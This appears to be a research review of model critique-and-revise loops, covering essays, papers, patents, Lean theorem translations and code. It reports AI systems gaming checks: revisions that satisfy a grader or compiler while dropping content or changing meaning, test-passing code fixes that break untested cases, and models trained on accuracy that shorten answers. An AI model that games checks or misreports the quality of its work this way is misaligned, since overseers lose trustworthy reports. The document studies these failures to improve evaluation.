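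The team ran the experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They let each role see either one or three previous rounds, which made four combinations and 92 sequences of essays per model. Three people rated each version using the same rubric. No rater saw two versions from the same sequence, so nobody could give an essay credit for having improved.

GPT-3.5 and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. GPT-3.5's scores then rose well above the human ones and levelled off, while the human ratings fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. On the other three criteria, the human ratings stopped improving after the first rewrite or fell in the last few rounds.

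A second GPT-3.5 judge was given one essay at a time and had no influence on the loop. Its scores stayed close to the human ratings, so the inflation can't simply be due to GPT-3.5 being a poor judge of essays. When the author and the judge in the loop were given the same number of previous rounds, there was a clear gap between that judge's scores and the human ratings, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When they were given different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

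Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. The judge may also give higher scores when the history shows that the author followed its advice, but this would not explain why the gap shrank when the judge was given more rounds than the author. With only 23 essays in each setting, a small but real gap could fail to reach statistical significance.

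GPT-4 overrated its essays less, and their human ratings were rising by the end. Both models date from 2023, so the size of the gap has little bearing on current models. Comparing scores with those of a fresh judge is still a useful test, because it takes only one extra scoring call per draft.

### Models that overrate their own revisions

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how much models overrate their own output, which they call self-bias. If $\hat{q}_i$ is the score a model gives its own text $i$ and $q_i$ is the text's true quality, then

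$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{q}_i - q_i)$$

Six models translated sentences into English from four languages, including Yoruba, and revised their translations for ten rounds. A new version replaced the old one only if the model gave it a higher score. The scores GPT-4 and Gemini gave themselves rose steadily, but comparison with human translations showed no improvement. One annotator checked 50 translations from Yoruba per model at the start and 50 at the end. On a 25-point scale, GPT-4's bias toward its own translations had grown from 8.1 to 14.6 and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6. Automatic measures did suggest that the English had become more fluent and easier to understand.

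One Yoruba sentence was about mice that used to have diabetes but no longer do. GPT-4's translation reversed the meaning, describing "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". Over two rewrites, GPT-4 changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then to "Presently", but kept the error. The human annotator scored both the first and final versions −11, while GPT-4's own score rose from −11 to 0, a perfect mark.

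When a separate feedback model with access to a correct translation marked the location and type of each error, GPT-4 corrected the meaning in its first rewrite, and the human score reached −1 after the second. GPT-4 had been able to fix the sentence earlier but had not detected the errors.

Xu and colleagues also had three of the models paraphrase another system's translations. The paraphrases were worse than the translations, but the models rated them as improvements. This suggests that models give higher scores to text in their own style, even when the content came from another system.

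A model may also miss errors because it treats the text as its own. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an experiment by Tsui in which 14 open models often left errors in their own output uncorrected but fixed identical errors in text presented as coming from another source. This blind spot averaged 64.5%. The paper therefore argues for reviewing a draft in a new session, which is consistent with the result from the fresh judge of essays.

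### What newer models do

Nobody seems to have repeated the essay experiment directly on current models, but *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) reports a similar loop, run in September 2026. A model downloaded a dataset, analysed it and wrote a short paper. A grader scored the work on 26 items, and the writer revised it twice. Seven models served as writer and grader in every combination, with three runs per pair. The average score rose from 59% to 76%.

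Alexander then had all seven models grade the final versions. The table compares each writer's score for its own work with the average score from the other six.

| Writer | Score from the other six models | Own score compared with theirs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94% | −7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 93% | −3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 86% | −1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 86% | +8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71% | +23 |
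| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | +37 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 36% | +4 |

The stronger models underrated their own work, and most of the weaker ones overrated it, some by a wide margin. Self-bias does not fully explain these gaps, because the models that overrated their own work also tended to score other models' work generously. Even so, a loop in which a weaker model grades its own drafts could easily stop too early.

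Much of the improvement also didn't depend on the critic. The other models gave the final versions an average of 78% when the writer had received feedback and 74% when it had revised with the same time and tools but no feedback. These averages leave out Haiku, which often invented its data and needed the critic to object. For Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the difference was one point. About half the score changes between rounds were no larger than the difference when the same grader scored the same draft more than once. These results suggest that the critic's advice didn't cause every rise in score, but without human raters they can't show how much the papers improved.

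*Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026) did include a human expert. The study had GPT-5.6 Sol write patent applications for nine inventions and revise them using a model judge's reports. In the fastest mode, the average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 out of 10 by the fourth round. Telling the model only to improve the draft raised the score to 6.33, so the critique added only 0.38 of the 1.28-point gain.

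A patent attorney independently scored a sample of the drafts. The judge's overall scores were 1.85 points higher on average, though the two ranked the drafts fairly similarly (a correlation of 0.72). They agreed well on the quality of the figures, but their scores for the strength of the claims, the part of a patent that defines what it protects, were almost uncorrelated. The claims may have been too similar in strength for a ranking to mean much, since the two sets of scores for them differed by only 0.32 points on average. But the comparison doesn't show that an attorney would have seen the same improvement from round to round.

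Model judges do not always inflate scores. In *LLM Review* (2026), models wrote stories and gave one another blind feedback. For stories by a small Llama model, the average difference between human ratings and the judge's scores was at most 0.02 on a five-point scale. However, the average ratings were all close to 4, so the test provides little evidence about whether the judge would notice a story getting worse.

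### When the critic is wrong and the reviser obeys

A critic can be too generous and approve a bad text, or it can object to the wrong things and make a good text worse. A reviser that follows those objections well may do more damage than one that ignores them.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested this by showing the critic a small model's answers but not the requests. The model answered requests whose constraints a program could check, then revised its answers. An editor in the critic's position might insist on capital letters in a reply that was supposed to be in lowercase.

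| Feedback to the reviser | Constraints met |
|---|---|
| None (original answers) | 84% |
| Critique from a model that had not seen the task | 70% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% |
| A correct list of the constraints that failed | 90% |

The losses grew with each round. A critic that saw the user's request but not the constraints did nearly as much damage. This often happens in practice, because an operator may put the constraints in a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) that the critic never receives. Kumar and colleagues also found a loss on factual questions when the critic saw the question but not the source material. The loss on arithmetic was too small to distinguish from noise.

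The revisers were small models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, and stronger models might reject more of the bad advice. Alexander's results also give a mild reason for caution about weak critics. The other models gave GPT-6 Sol's final papers 95% when Opus 5.5 was the critic and 91% when the much weaker Haiku was. With three runs per pair, the difference could be chance.

Inaccurate critiques did little harm in *Constitutional AI*, but the reviser in that paper also had a general instruction to remove harmful content. A reviser that relies on the critic to find out what is wrong has no such protection.

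### Papers that a model writes, reviews and revises

Peer review is a revision loop, and researchers have simulated it with models in every role. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) started with 100 papers by people and 100 by an AI system built on DeepSeek models, which made up its experimental results instead of running the experiments. DeepSeek-R1 reviewed all the papers and scored them from 1 to 10. Papers with an average score below 6 counted as rejected, and a model revised them based on the reviews.

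After the first revision, the average score rose by 0.30 points for the model-written papers, from 5.79 to 6.09, and by 0.36 points for the human-written papers, from 5.66 to 6.02. Both averages crossed the threshold for acceptance.

Part of this gain probably comes from the way the team chose the papers. A paper can score below 6 because it is weak or because the reviewer happened to be harsh, and in the second case its score would tend to rise without any revision. The scores that other models gave the same model-written papers support this explanation:

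| Reviewer | Before revision | After revision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the critic in the loop | 5.79 | 6.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.01 | 6.20 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 6.07 | 6.17 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 6.10 | 6.10 | 0.00 |

The other three models gave the original papers higher scores and showed less improvement after revision. General leniency doesn't explain the higher starting scores, at least for GPT-4o and Gemini, because their average scores on a broader sample of model-written papers were nearly the same as DeepSeek-R1's. A loop that revises only its low-scoring drafts will therefore tend to overstate how much revision improved them.

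The revisions did fix some real problems. Li and colleagues looked at 174 issues from the first reviews that editing could have resolved, and judged that 81 (47%) had improved. That is decent evidence of repair, although the judges were co-authors. They compared only the paragraphs relevant to each issue, so they would not have noticed if a revision had dropped a result elsewhere.

Scores also rose when a model polished the wording of 40% of a human-written paper while keeping the content, from an average of 5.69 to 5.94. This gain of 0.25 is close to the gains from full revision, though those were measured on different papers. But in the 15 pairs where the reviewer most favoured a model-written paper over a human-written one on the same topic, human readers preferred the human-written paper 57% of the time and the model-written one 33%.

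DeepSeek-R1 also gave lower scores to human-written papers whose abstracts contained more words such as "bias", "risk" and "limitation". This is a correlation, and those papers may have differed in other ways. But if these topics do lower the score, a reviser could raise it by playing down a paper's limitations, which are often what a careful reader most needs to know.

### The penalty on hedging

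In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of cautious wording. They had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a hedged version of each of 504 papers submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, with instructions to leave the scientific content unchanged. Six models then reviewed every version separately.

| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Same score | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when hedged |
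|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 39% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36% | 10% | 55% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 26% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

All six models preferred the confident version, by ratios from 1.3 to 7. Gemma and Qwen rated nearly everything above the threshold, so wording rarely changed their decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference, even though its scores for the original papers agreed with human reviewers slightly better than the human reviewers agreed with each other.

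The penalty for adding hedges is better established than the reward for removing them. The hedged versions had 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six models scored the hedged versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident versions significantly above them. In a further test with three of the models, adding hedges to confident papers lowered the scores every time.

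In a loop, this could discourage a reviser from adding a justified caveat. Suppose the first draft of a report says that a road closure caused a drop in pollution, and the reviser adds "probably" after noticing a gap in the data. If the reviser sees the score fall, it has a reason to remove the word. Macharla Vasu and colleagues did not run a loop, so whether revisers respond this way remains untested. Authors could also exploit such biases deliberately, but a loop can drift towards overconfidence without anyone intending it.

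Hedging can change a claim as well as its style, though the study treats it only as style. In one of its sample passages, the original describes a method that changes a paper's wording "while preserving" its content. The hedged version has "while seeking to preserve", which no longer promises that the method succeeds. A reviewer could reasonably think less of the second method, so some of the preference for confident versions may be a response to the weaker claims in the hedged ones. The preference is still a problem, because the evidence behind both versions is the same, and an author who is honest about weak evidence would get the lower score.

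### Telling clearer writing from an inflated score

It is fair for clearer writing to earn a higher score, because a paper that readers can follow more easily has improved, even if its findings are the same. In *HLER* (2026), an AI system wrote and revised economics papers, and a model reviewer's overall score rose from 4.8 to 6.3 out of 10. The clarity score rose by 2.1 points and the novelty score by only 0.3, as one would hope, since rewriting a paper doesn't make its idea more original.

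The reply is less convincing when clearer or bolder wording also raises the scores for evidence and method. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that reviewers wrote more favourably about the methodology, theory and contribution of the confident papers, although none of these had changed. Comments on presentation improved even more, but that improvement barely correlated with the change in overall score. The team also rewrote the papers to make the English sound either more native or less native. The more native-sounding versions also received better comments on presentation, but not consistently higher overall scores. Better presentation therefore doesn't seem to explain the preference for confidence.

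To separate clarity from inflation, an experiment could score several versions of each text:

| Version | What its score helps to show |
|---|---|
| The original, scored a second time | How much scores change by chance |
| The original with clearer wording but every claim and hedge intact | The effect of style |
| The revision from the loop | The total gain |
| The clearer original with several claims removed or made false | Whether good style hides damaged content |

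Suppose a set of texts averages 5.7 at first, 5.8 when the same critic scores it again, 6.0 when only the wording is made clearer, and 6.1 after the revision loop. Then 0.1 points of the gain would come from chance, 0.2 from style and only 0.1 from other changes. People who don't know which version is which should score the same texts, because a second model may share the critic's biases.

The readers should also answer questions about the text, including how certain its author is of each claim. If the rewrite helps them answer correctly, its higher clarity score is justified. If it impresses them more but they answer less accurately, it has misled them.

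The damaged version matters because a critic that responds to style can still be useful if it also detects when content gets worse. Alexander ran a version of this test, planting seven faults, one at a time, in a high-scoring paper and its code. Only one, replacing the real data with simulated data, substantially affected the scores.

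## When the critic is a compiler or a test suite

Compilers and test suites apply fixed rules, so a draft that breaks a rule fails however confident or polished its wording is. But a draft can satisfy every rule and still have the wrong content. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had a model translate 227 mathematical statements into a language that a computer can check, using the compiler's error messages to revise its drafts. Of the final translations, 198 compiled, but two models used as judges rated only 131 of those as keeping the original meaning.

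### What the Lean compiler checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical theorems and proofs, and it checks every step of a proof. A person or a model first has to translate the theorem from English, writing "sorry" where the proof will go. At this stage, Lean checks only that the statement is well formed, for example that every term exists in its library and that nothing adds a number to a shape. The English text isn't part of its input, so Lean can accept a translation that means something different from the original theorem.

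Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, give an example based on a standard theorem: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. Roughly, a path that includes both its ends has a highest point. They wrote three versions in Lean, and all three compile:

- The first is faithful.
- The second drops the condition that the set is not empty. This makes the theorem false, because a path with no points has no highest point.
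- The third swaps "there is" and "for every". The original promises one point at least as high as all the others. The swapped version promises that for every point there is one at least as high, which is always true because each point is as high as itself.

Requiring a proof of the theorem would expose the second version, which is false and so can't be proved, but not the third, which is very easy to prove.

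### Translations that compile but mean something else

Zhang and colleagues took their statements from four university textbooks. GPT-5.2 translated them, and it could get a draft from another model, search Lean's library and run the compiler. A run ended when a draft compiled, when the model reported success or after 24 steps. The prompt included an instruction to check the meaning before finishing, but nothing enforced it.

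GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then graded each translation that compiled on a scale of 0 to 10, and a translation counted as faithful only if both gave it at least 9. Three people who had not seen the grades reviewed all 67 translations that compiled but missed this threshold. By majority vote, they judged 54 unfaithful and 13 faithful, so at least 27% of the compiling translations did not state the original theorem. The reviewers often disagreed. One called 22 of the 67 faithful, while another accepted only 8 of the 62 they scored. The models' approvals were more reliable than their rejections, since an expert who checked 70 approved translations agreed with 67.

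One of the confirmed errors is hard to see even with both versions side by side. The original says that a set of matrices closed under products and inverses must contain the identity matrix. The Lean version has the same conditions and the same conclusion. But Lean's library assigns an "inverse" of zero to any matrix that has no inverse, so a set containing only the zero matrix meets all the conditions without containing the identity. The textbook implicitly assumes that every matrix in the set has an inverse, and the translation lost that assumption. Gemini and one of the three reviewers both gave the translation 10 out of 10.

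Another error involves a condition that the original requires every loop in a region to meet. The Lean version keeps the condition but never refers to the loop after introducing it, so the condition always holds.

### How much of the repair is real

Compiler feedback is still useful despite these errors. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. With only the compiler's feedback, it produced 203 that compiled, and the judges accepted 127. The feedback nearly tripled the number of faithful translations, but it also raised the number that compiled with the wrong meaning from 9 to 76.

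Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, ran a similar comparison on 300 competition problems. Their system, Sage, uses Qwen3.6 27B, a fairly small open model, to write a first translation in four stages and then revise it for up to five rounds. In one setting, the model also received an informal proof in English, which contains the answer to the problem. An independent judge, Gemma 4 31B, assessed each translation four times, and the translation passed only if the judge approved it every time.

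| Setting and feedback | Compiles | Compiles and passes the independent judge |
|---|---|---|
| Proof supplied, no feedback | 68.0% | 52.7% |
| Proof supplied, compiler feedback | 95.0% | 75.0% |
| No proof, no feedback | 62.0% | 29.7% |
| No proof, compiler feedback | 95.7% | 42.7% |

When the proof was supplied, compiler feedback made 81 more of the 300 translations compile, and 67 more both compiled and passed the judge, so most of that gain was real repair. Without the proof, 101 more compiled, but only 39 more both compiled and passed the judge.

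The table below also shows what share of the compiling translations were faithful. The last column covers only the extra translations that compiled once the model had feedback.

| Experiment | Faithful share without feedback | Faithful share with compiler feedback | Faithful share of the extra translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sage, proof supplied | 77% | 79% | 83% |
| Sage, no proof | 48% | 45% | 39% |
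| GPT-5.2 on textbook statements | 83% | 63% | 55% |

When the model had a proof, the translations that compiled only after feedback were at least as faithful as those that compiled on the first try. A proof makes clear what the theorem should say, so the reviser has less to guess when it fixes an error. When Sage had no proof, fewer than half of the compiling translations were faithful even before revision began, so most of the unfaithfulness was already present in the first drafts.

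The fall from 83% to 63% in the textbook experiment may have happened because feedback adds harder statements to those that compile on the first attempt, which tend to be easy. The fall looks more like damage from the loop, but only eight statements lost a faithful translation when feedback was added, while 90 gained one. So the loop seldom ruined a good translation. More often, it took a statement with no working translation and produced one that compiled but was wrong. That can still do harm, because people may build on a file that compiles, when they would have discarded one that didn't.

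Two other results from Zhang and colleagues help show when to doubt a translation that compiles. When the model could search Lean's library as well as run the compiler, the number of translations that compiled but were rejected fell from 76 to 57, and the number accepted rose slightly, from 127 to 132. The model also ran the compiler less often, perhaps because it could look up the right term instead of trying alternatives until one compiled.

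With compiler feedback, 83% of the runs that took one or two steps ended in a faithful translation, compared with 12% of those that took 19 to 24. Hard statements take longer, so the extra steps didn't necessarily cause the errors. But a long run was still a strong warning sign, so someone with time to check only some of the results should start with the ones that needed the most repairs.

### Adding a critic that checks the meaning

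The full version of Sage adds a second critic to the loop. After each draft, Qwen3.6 compares the Lean statement with the English one, lists anything missing, wrong or added, and proposes a repair. The reviser receives these comments along with the compiler's errors, and is instructed to prioritize meaning over compilation. A draft passes only when both the compiler and Qwen3.6 accept it.

| Feedback, with proof supplied | Compiles and passes the loop's own judge | Compiles and passes the independent judge |
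|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 52.7% |
| Compiler | 74.7% | 75.0% |
| Compiler and the loop's own judge | 93.7% | 77.3% |

The two judges gave almost the same results until one of them was added to the loop. That judge's pass rate then rose by 19 points, while the independent judge's rose by 2.3 points, or seven of the 300 problems. The same thing happened when Hirtz and colleagues replaced the four stages with a single prompt. The pass rate rose from 73.3% to 96.3% with the loop's judge and from 74.3% to 76.3% with the independent one.

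Some rise was inevitable because the loop revises until its own judge, the same model as the writer, accepts the result or the rounds run out. Part of the rise could be a real improvement in how well the Lean code follows the library's usual style, which only the loop's judge checks, but better style doesn't make a statement more faithful.

Hirtz and colleagues argue that the independent judge is biased. They took its prompt from an earlier project, and the examples in that prompt favour statements that contain the answer. One example approves a translation with the numerical answer filled in, and another rejects a translation for leaving the prover to find the answer. To see how much this mattered, they sorted the judge's reasons for rejecting translations. In 76.8% of Sage's 138 rejections, one of the reasons was that the statement left the answer open.

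The objection is reasonable, but it explains little of the gap in the table. The audit covers only the runs without proofs. When Sage had a proof, about 90% of its statements contained the answer, which the judge supposedly prefers. Qwen3.6 also sorted the reasons into categories, so the audit relied on the model whose work was in dispute.

A better defence of the loop's judge is its accuracy in other tests, although nobody had revised the translations in those tests to satisfy it. It agreed with expert labels on 85.7% of 859 translations in one public collection and 88.8% of 3,752 in another. On 45 translations chosen to be difficult, it agreed with the majority of three people 71.1% of the time. A judge can be much less accurate on drafts that a loop has revised until the judge approves them. Since no people graded the final translations from the loops with and without the second critic,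 the true gain from adding that critic remains uncertain. The independent judge is also strict, because it requires four approvals out of four, so 2.3 points may understate the gain.

The second critic helped more without proofs. The independent judge's pass rate rose from 42.7% to 50.3%, even though its alleged bias should count against Sage in this setting. A critic that checks meaning can catch more errors when the first drafts are less faithful.

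The gap between the judges was smaller for a newer version of the model. With proofs supplied, 95.7% of the translations by Qwen3.8 27B passed the loop's judge and 85.7% passed the independent one, a gap of 10 points compared with 16 for Qwen3.6.

### Questions that turn into answers

Nearly all of the 300 problems are questions, such as "find the smallest value". A Lean theorem has to make a claim, so a translator without the answer should state that a smallest value exists and leave the prover to find it. Many models guess the answer instead and write it into the theorem.

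When the model wrote the whole statement from a single prompt, 70.9% of the translations that compiled contained a guessed answer, even with feedback from both the compiler and the loop's judge. The rate was 2.7% for Sage, whose instructions forbid the model to solve the problem. A guessed answer is a form of semantic drift because it adds something nobody asked for, and it can turn an open question into a false claim.

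The independent judge still passed more of the single prompt's translations (55.3%) than Sage's (50.3%). That ranking is misleading if the aim is to translate the question, because a lucky guess can lead the judge to pass a statement that no longer translates the question.

Leaving the answer open can create a different problem. Hirtz and colleagues give the example "Determine all real numbers $x$ such that $x^2 - 4 = 0$." A translator might write that there is a set containing exactly those numbers. A prover can then name "the set of numbers for which $x^2 - 4 = 0$" and finish without finding 2 or −2. The translation is close to the English, but proving it no longer requires solving the problem. The suggested remedy is to ask for a finite list instead of a set, which forces the prover to write the numbers down.

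### Tightening the rules after each failure

If a translation can pass by leaving something out, one response is to add a rule against that particular omission. Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, did this while building a system that translates theorems from research papers into Lean to check whether they are new. Each new rule stopped one kind of failure, and then another kind got through:

1. At first, a file only had to compile. All five files in the first run were empty, and an empty file has no errors.
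2. Porto then required at least one real definition or theorem. A file passed by defining a special kind of number, the congruent number, as simply "True".
3. A stricter prompt against trivial definitions produced a correct definition of congruent numbers, but the theorem about them was missing.
4. Another file put "sorry" inside a supporting definition. The term had a name and a type, but no content.
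5. In the last case, the original theorem said that two conditions always occur together. The translation said only that one implies the other, so half the theorem had gone.

In a test on ten papers, seven translations compiled. Porto then read those seven and judged four of them faithful. The sample is too small to give a useful rate, and all four came from papers that Porto had also used to choose the model.

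The five failures support the claim that rules about a file's form can't establish what it means. Porto's conclusion, that no automatic test can replace a human audit, is broader. An automatic check that also used the original text could have detected that half the theorem was missing, though it would make mistakes too.

### Translating back and comparing

Amrollahi and colleagues tested a check of this kind on 227 Texas laws about traffic and wildlife. A model translates each law into formal logic, then back into English, then into logic again. A program called a solver checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they aren't, at least one of the three translations changed the meaning. A model then identifies that translation, revises it and redoes the steps after it, for up to three rounds.

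Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each processed both sets of laws. Between 45% and 67% of the laws in each run passed before repair, and between 79% and 86% passed after it. The solver's verdict is exact, but it applies only to the two logical versions, not to the original law.

This check can miss errors in the first translation because it compares the two logical versions only with each other. Suppose a law requires drivers to stop for a school bus unless a barrier divides the road. If the first translation drops the exception, the back-translation into English will omit it too, and the second logical version will match the first. The translation then passes the check despite the error. Someone who doesn't know formal logic can still catch it by comparing the back-translation with the original law.

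Amrollahi and colleagues automated that comparison with two-way entailment. Over the four main runs, the number of laws that passed rose from 258 before repair to 378 afterwards. In both groups, the entailment model classed 15% of the back-translations as unrelated to the original or in conflict with it. So, by this rough measure, the repair loop did not make the average pass less trustworthy.

One of the researchers also read 25 translations without knowing the solver's verdict. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor error. Of the 11 that had failed, eight were faithful and three had minor errors. This small sample gives only a rough indication, but it suggests that a failure is weak evidence against the first translation, because the error may have arisen in translating back.

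Finding the faulty step was harder than fixing it, and a reviser can only make a local repair if the critic identifies the right step. When prompted to check the steps in order and stop at the first fault, GPT-5.2 placed the fault in the first translation in 83% of its diagnoses for the traffic laws and 97% for the wildlife laws. When the researchers prompted it to consider all three steps together, those figures fell to 9% and 16%. When Claude made the diagnoses and GPT-5.2 still did the repairs, the final pass rate rose from 83% to 91% for traffic and from 79% to 95% for wildlife.

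### When most of the critic's objections are wrong

Newer models make far fewer of these translation errors. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave their textbook statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with no tools and only one attempt. Their translations compiled 94% and 96% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2 with all its tools. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83% of each model's translations.

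That left 54 compiling translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed them and attributed only four of the rejections to translation errors. They blamed the rest on mistakes by GPT-5.2, flaws in the textbook statements, or both. GPT-5.2 certainly made some mistakes, because it gave different grades to the two translations in each of nine pairs that Lean proved equivalent.

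The low error count may be an underestimate. Opus 5.5 reviewed some of its own work, and in an earlier test the same review procedure missed about one in six errors that people had confirmed. Nobody checked the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training. The experiment had no revision loop, so it doesn't show what these models do when a compiler keeps rejecting their drafts.

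Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula from medical testing. Let $e$ be the share of compiling translations that are wrong, $f$ the share of faithful translations that the judge rejects, and $m$ the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m)+(1-e)f}$$

Suppose the judge accepts 10% of wrong translations and rejects 10% of faithful ones. If 30% of the translations are wrong, 79% of its rejections are justified, but if only 1% are wrong, that share falls to 8%. The judge's error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second it has few wrong translations to catch and many faithful ones to reject by mistake.

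Upgrading the reviser in a revision loop while keeping the old critic can make the critic's objections less reliable on average and riskier to follow.

### Code that passes its tests

Mistaken objections can make programs worse too. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026) tested Self-Refine on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. With a language model as the critic, the loop did not reliably raise the share of problems solved, and often lowered it. Critics reported faults in programs that worked, and the reviser introduced bugs trying to fix them. Smaller critics made this worse. They also raised the total cost, because the extra rounds they caused cost more than the cheaper model saved.

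A good test suite would have passed the working programs and ended the loop. It runs the program on chosen inputs and reports a failure only when the results differ from the expected ones, although a badly written test can reject correct code. Running the full suite after every revision also catches repairs that break something that worked before, but only for inputs the tests cover.

A hypothetical program calculates parking fees. The first 30 minutes are free, and after that drivers pay £2 for each hour or part of an hour, up to £12 a day. The first version correctly charges nothing for stays of up to 30 minutes, but for longer stays it doesn't subtract the free half-hour before rounding up to full hours. One of the program's three tests, for a 90-minute stay, fails because the program charges £4 instead of £2. The reviser makes the program round down instead of up, and all three tests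 pass.

| Length of stay | Correct fee | Fee before the repair | Fee after the repair | In the test suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | £0 | £0 | £0 | Yes |
| 45 minutes | £2 | £2 | £0 | No |
| 90 minutes | £2 | £4 | £2 | Yes |
| 10 hours | £12 | £12 | £12 | Yes |

The reviser acted on all of the critic's feedback, so the incorporation rate is 100%. But the revised code charges nothing for a 45-minute stay, which the original code charged correctly. The tests can't detect this error, so someone who reads only the test results will conclude that the repair worked.

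The oversized repairs in *When Models Edit Too Much* carry a similar risk. A repair that changes the form of a function's output may be harmless, or it may break another program that depends on the old form.

Running the old and new versions on many of the same inputs and listing every difference in output would expose the parking error. The list would include the 90-minute fee, which had to change for the failing test to pass, and the 45-minute fee, which nobody asked the reviser to change. The comparison doesn't show which fee is correct, so someone still has to check the differences against the original parking rules.

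## Deciding whether a pass is a repair

A pass shows that the critic has stopped objecting. The reviser may have corrected the faults, or it may have deleted the faulty sentences along with several sound ones. To tell which, an auditor can sort the flagged points by what happened to them, look for true content that has disappeared, test whether the critique caused the improvement, and have people check a sample. The auditor needs the original, the final text, the critic's comments from every round, and the claim list.

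### Sorting the flagged points

Suppose a museum's report says that "visits rose by 40% during the free-entry year", and the critic objects that the figure has no source. Any of these five responses might satisfy the critic:

| Outcome | The sentence afterwards | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | Visits rose by 14% during the free-entry year. | Whether the museum's records give the new figure |
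| Newly supported | Visits rose by 40% during the free-entry year, according to the museum's ticket records. | Whether those records exist and give that figure |
| Qualified | Visits rose by 40% in the first month of the free-entry year. | Whether the narrower claim is true |
| Deleted | (No sentence) | Whether the reader needed the information |
| Reworded with the fault intact | Visitor numbers grew by two-fifths during the free-entry year. | Whether only the wording has changed |

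If the records show a rise of 14%, the correction is a full repair. Deletion removes the error, but the reader no longer learns that visits rose. The rewording leaves the error in place.

A change that looks like a correction can introduce an error, because the critic's evidence may be misleading. In *RARR*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) built an early system that searches the web for evidence about a text and edits the text to match what it finds. One text correctly said that a television series had aired on NBC from 1988 to 1992. The system found a page inviting people to watch the series on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and changed NBC to MeTV.

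A good correction can also leave other sentences inconsistent with it. Another example in *RARR* starts with the argument that Homer Simpson has five fingers and so needs only one hand to count to five. The system changed five fingers to four but kept the conclusion.

*EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) measured this problem with 122 editing tasks on computer-generated research papers. In one task, the size of a dataset changes from 215 documents to 80, so a sentence elsewhere that mentions "a few hundred items" has to change too. Models nearly always updated sentences that repeated the old number. When sentences relied on the old information but worded it more loosely, the five systems tested in May 2026 updated between 15% and 71% of them, and the best system used a Claude Opus model. For every corrected fact, the auditor should therefore look for other claims that relied on the old version.

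Deletion is right when a claim is false and has no true counterpart worth stating. If the museum's report says that no other museum has tried free entry, and several have, the sentence can be deleted. Deletion is also right when nobody can find evidence for a claim that readers would rely on, or when the critic had good reason to ask for its removal. It is wrong when the correct figure is available, when a true claim only needs a source, or when adding a condition would make the claim accurate. If the missing information matters to the reader, the reviser should state the gap, for example by writing that the museum did not record visitors' ages.

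Automatic systems differ in how they handle claims for which they find no evidence. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their system tends to keep such claims, including some that it should remove. *FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) instead flags them for removal, which can delete true claims that the search failed to confirm.

### Success by omission

Suppose a text makes 20 claims and 15 are true, so its accuracy is 75%. The table compares three revisions.

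| Revision | Claims left | True claims left | Accuracy | Share of the original true claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 75% | 100% |
| Delete the 5 false claims | 15 | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Delete the 5 false claims and 7 true ones | 8 | 8 | 100% | 53% |
| Correct the 5 false claims | 20 | 20 | 100% | 100% |

All three revisions are fully accurate, but one has lost nearly half the true content. A critic that looks only for false claims has nothing to flag in it.

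Researchers who train models to be accurate have seen them take the same shortcut. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found that a model rewarded only for accuracy learned to write much shorter, less detailed answers, since it is easier to state one correct fact than 50. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports similarly evasive answers. It also reports that rewarding the number of claims instead made answers longer but less accurate.

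*RARR* offers an early solution, which is to score a revision separately for attribution and preservation. Attribution is the share of sentences that the retrieved evidence fully supports, as judged by people. Preservation combines a human judgement with edit distance:

$$P = P_{\text{intent}} \times \max\left(1 - \frac{\text{Lev}(x,y)}{\text{length}(x)},\; 0\right)$$

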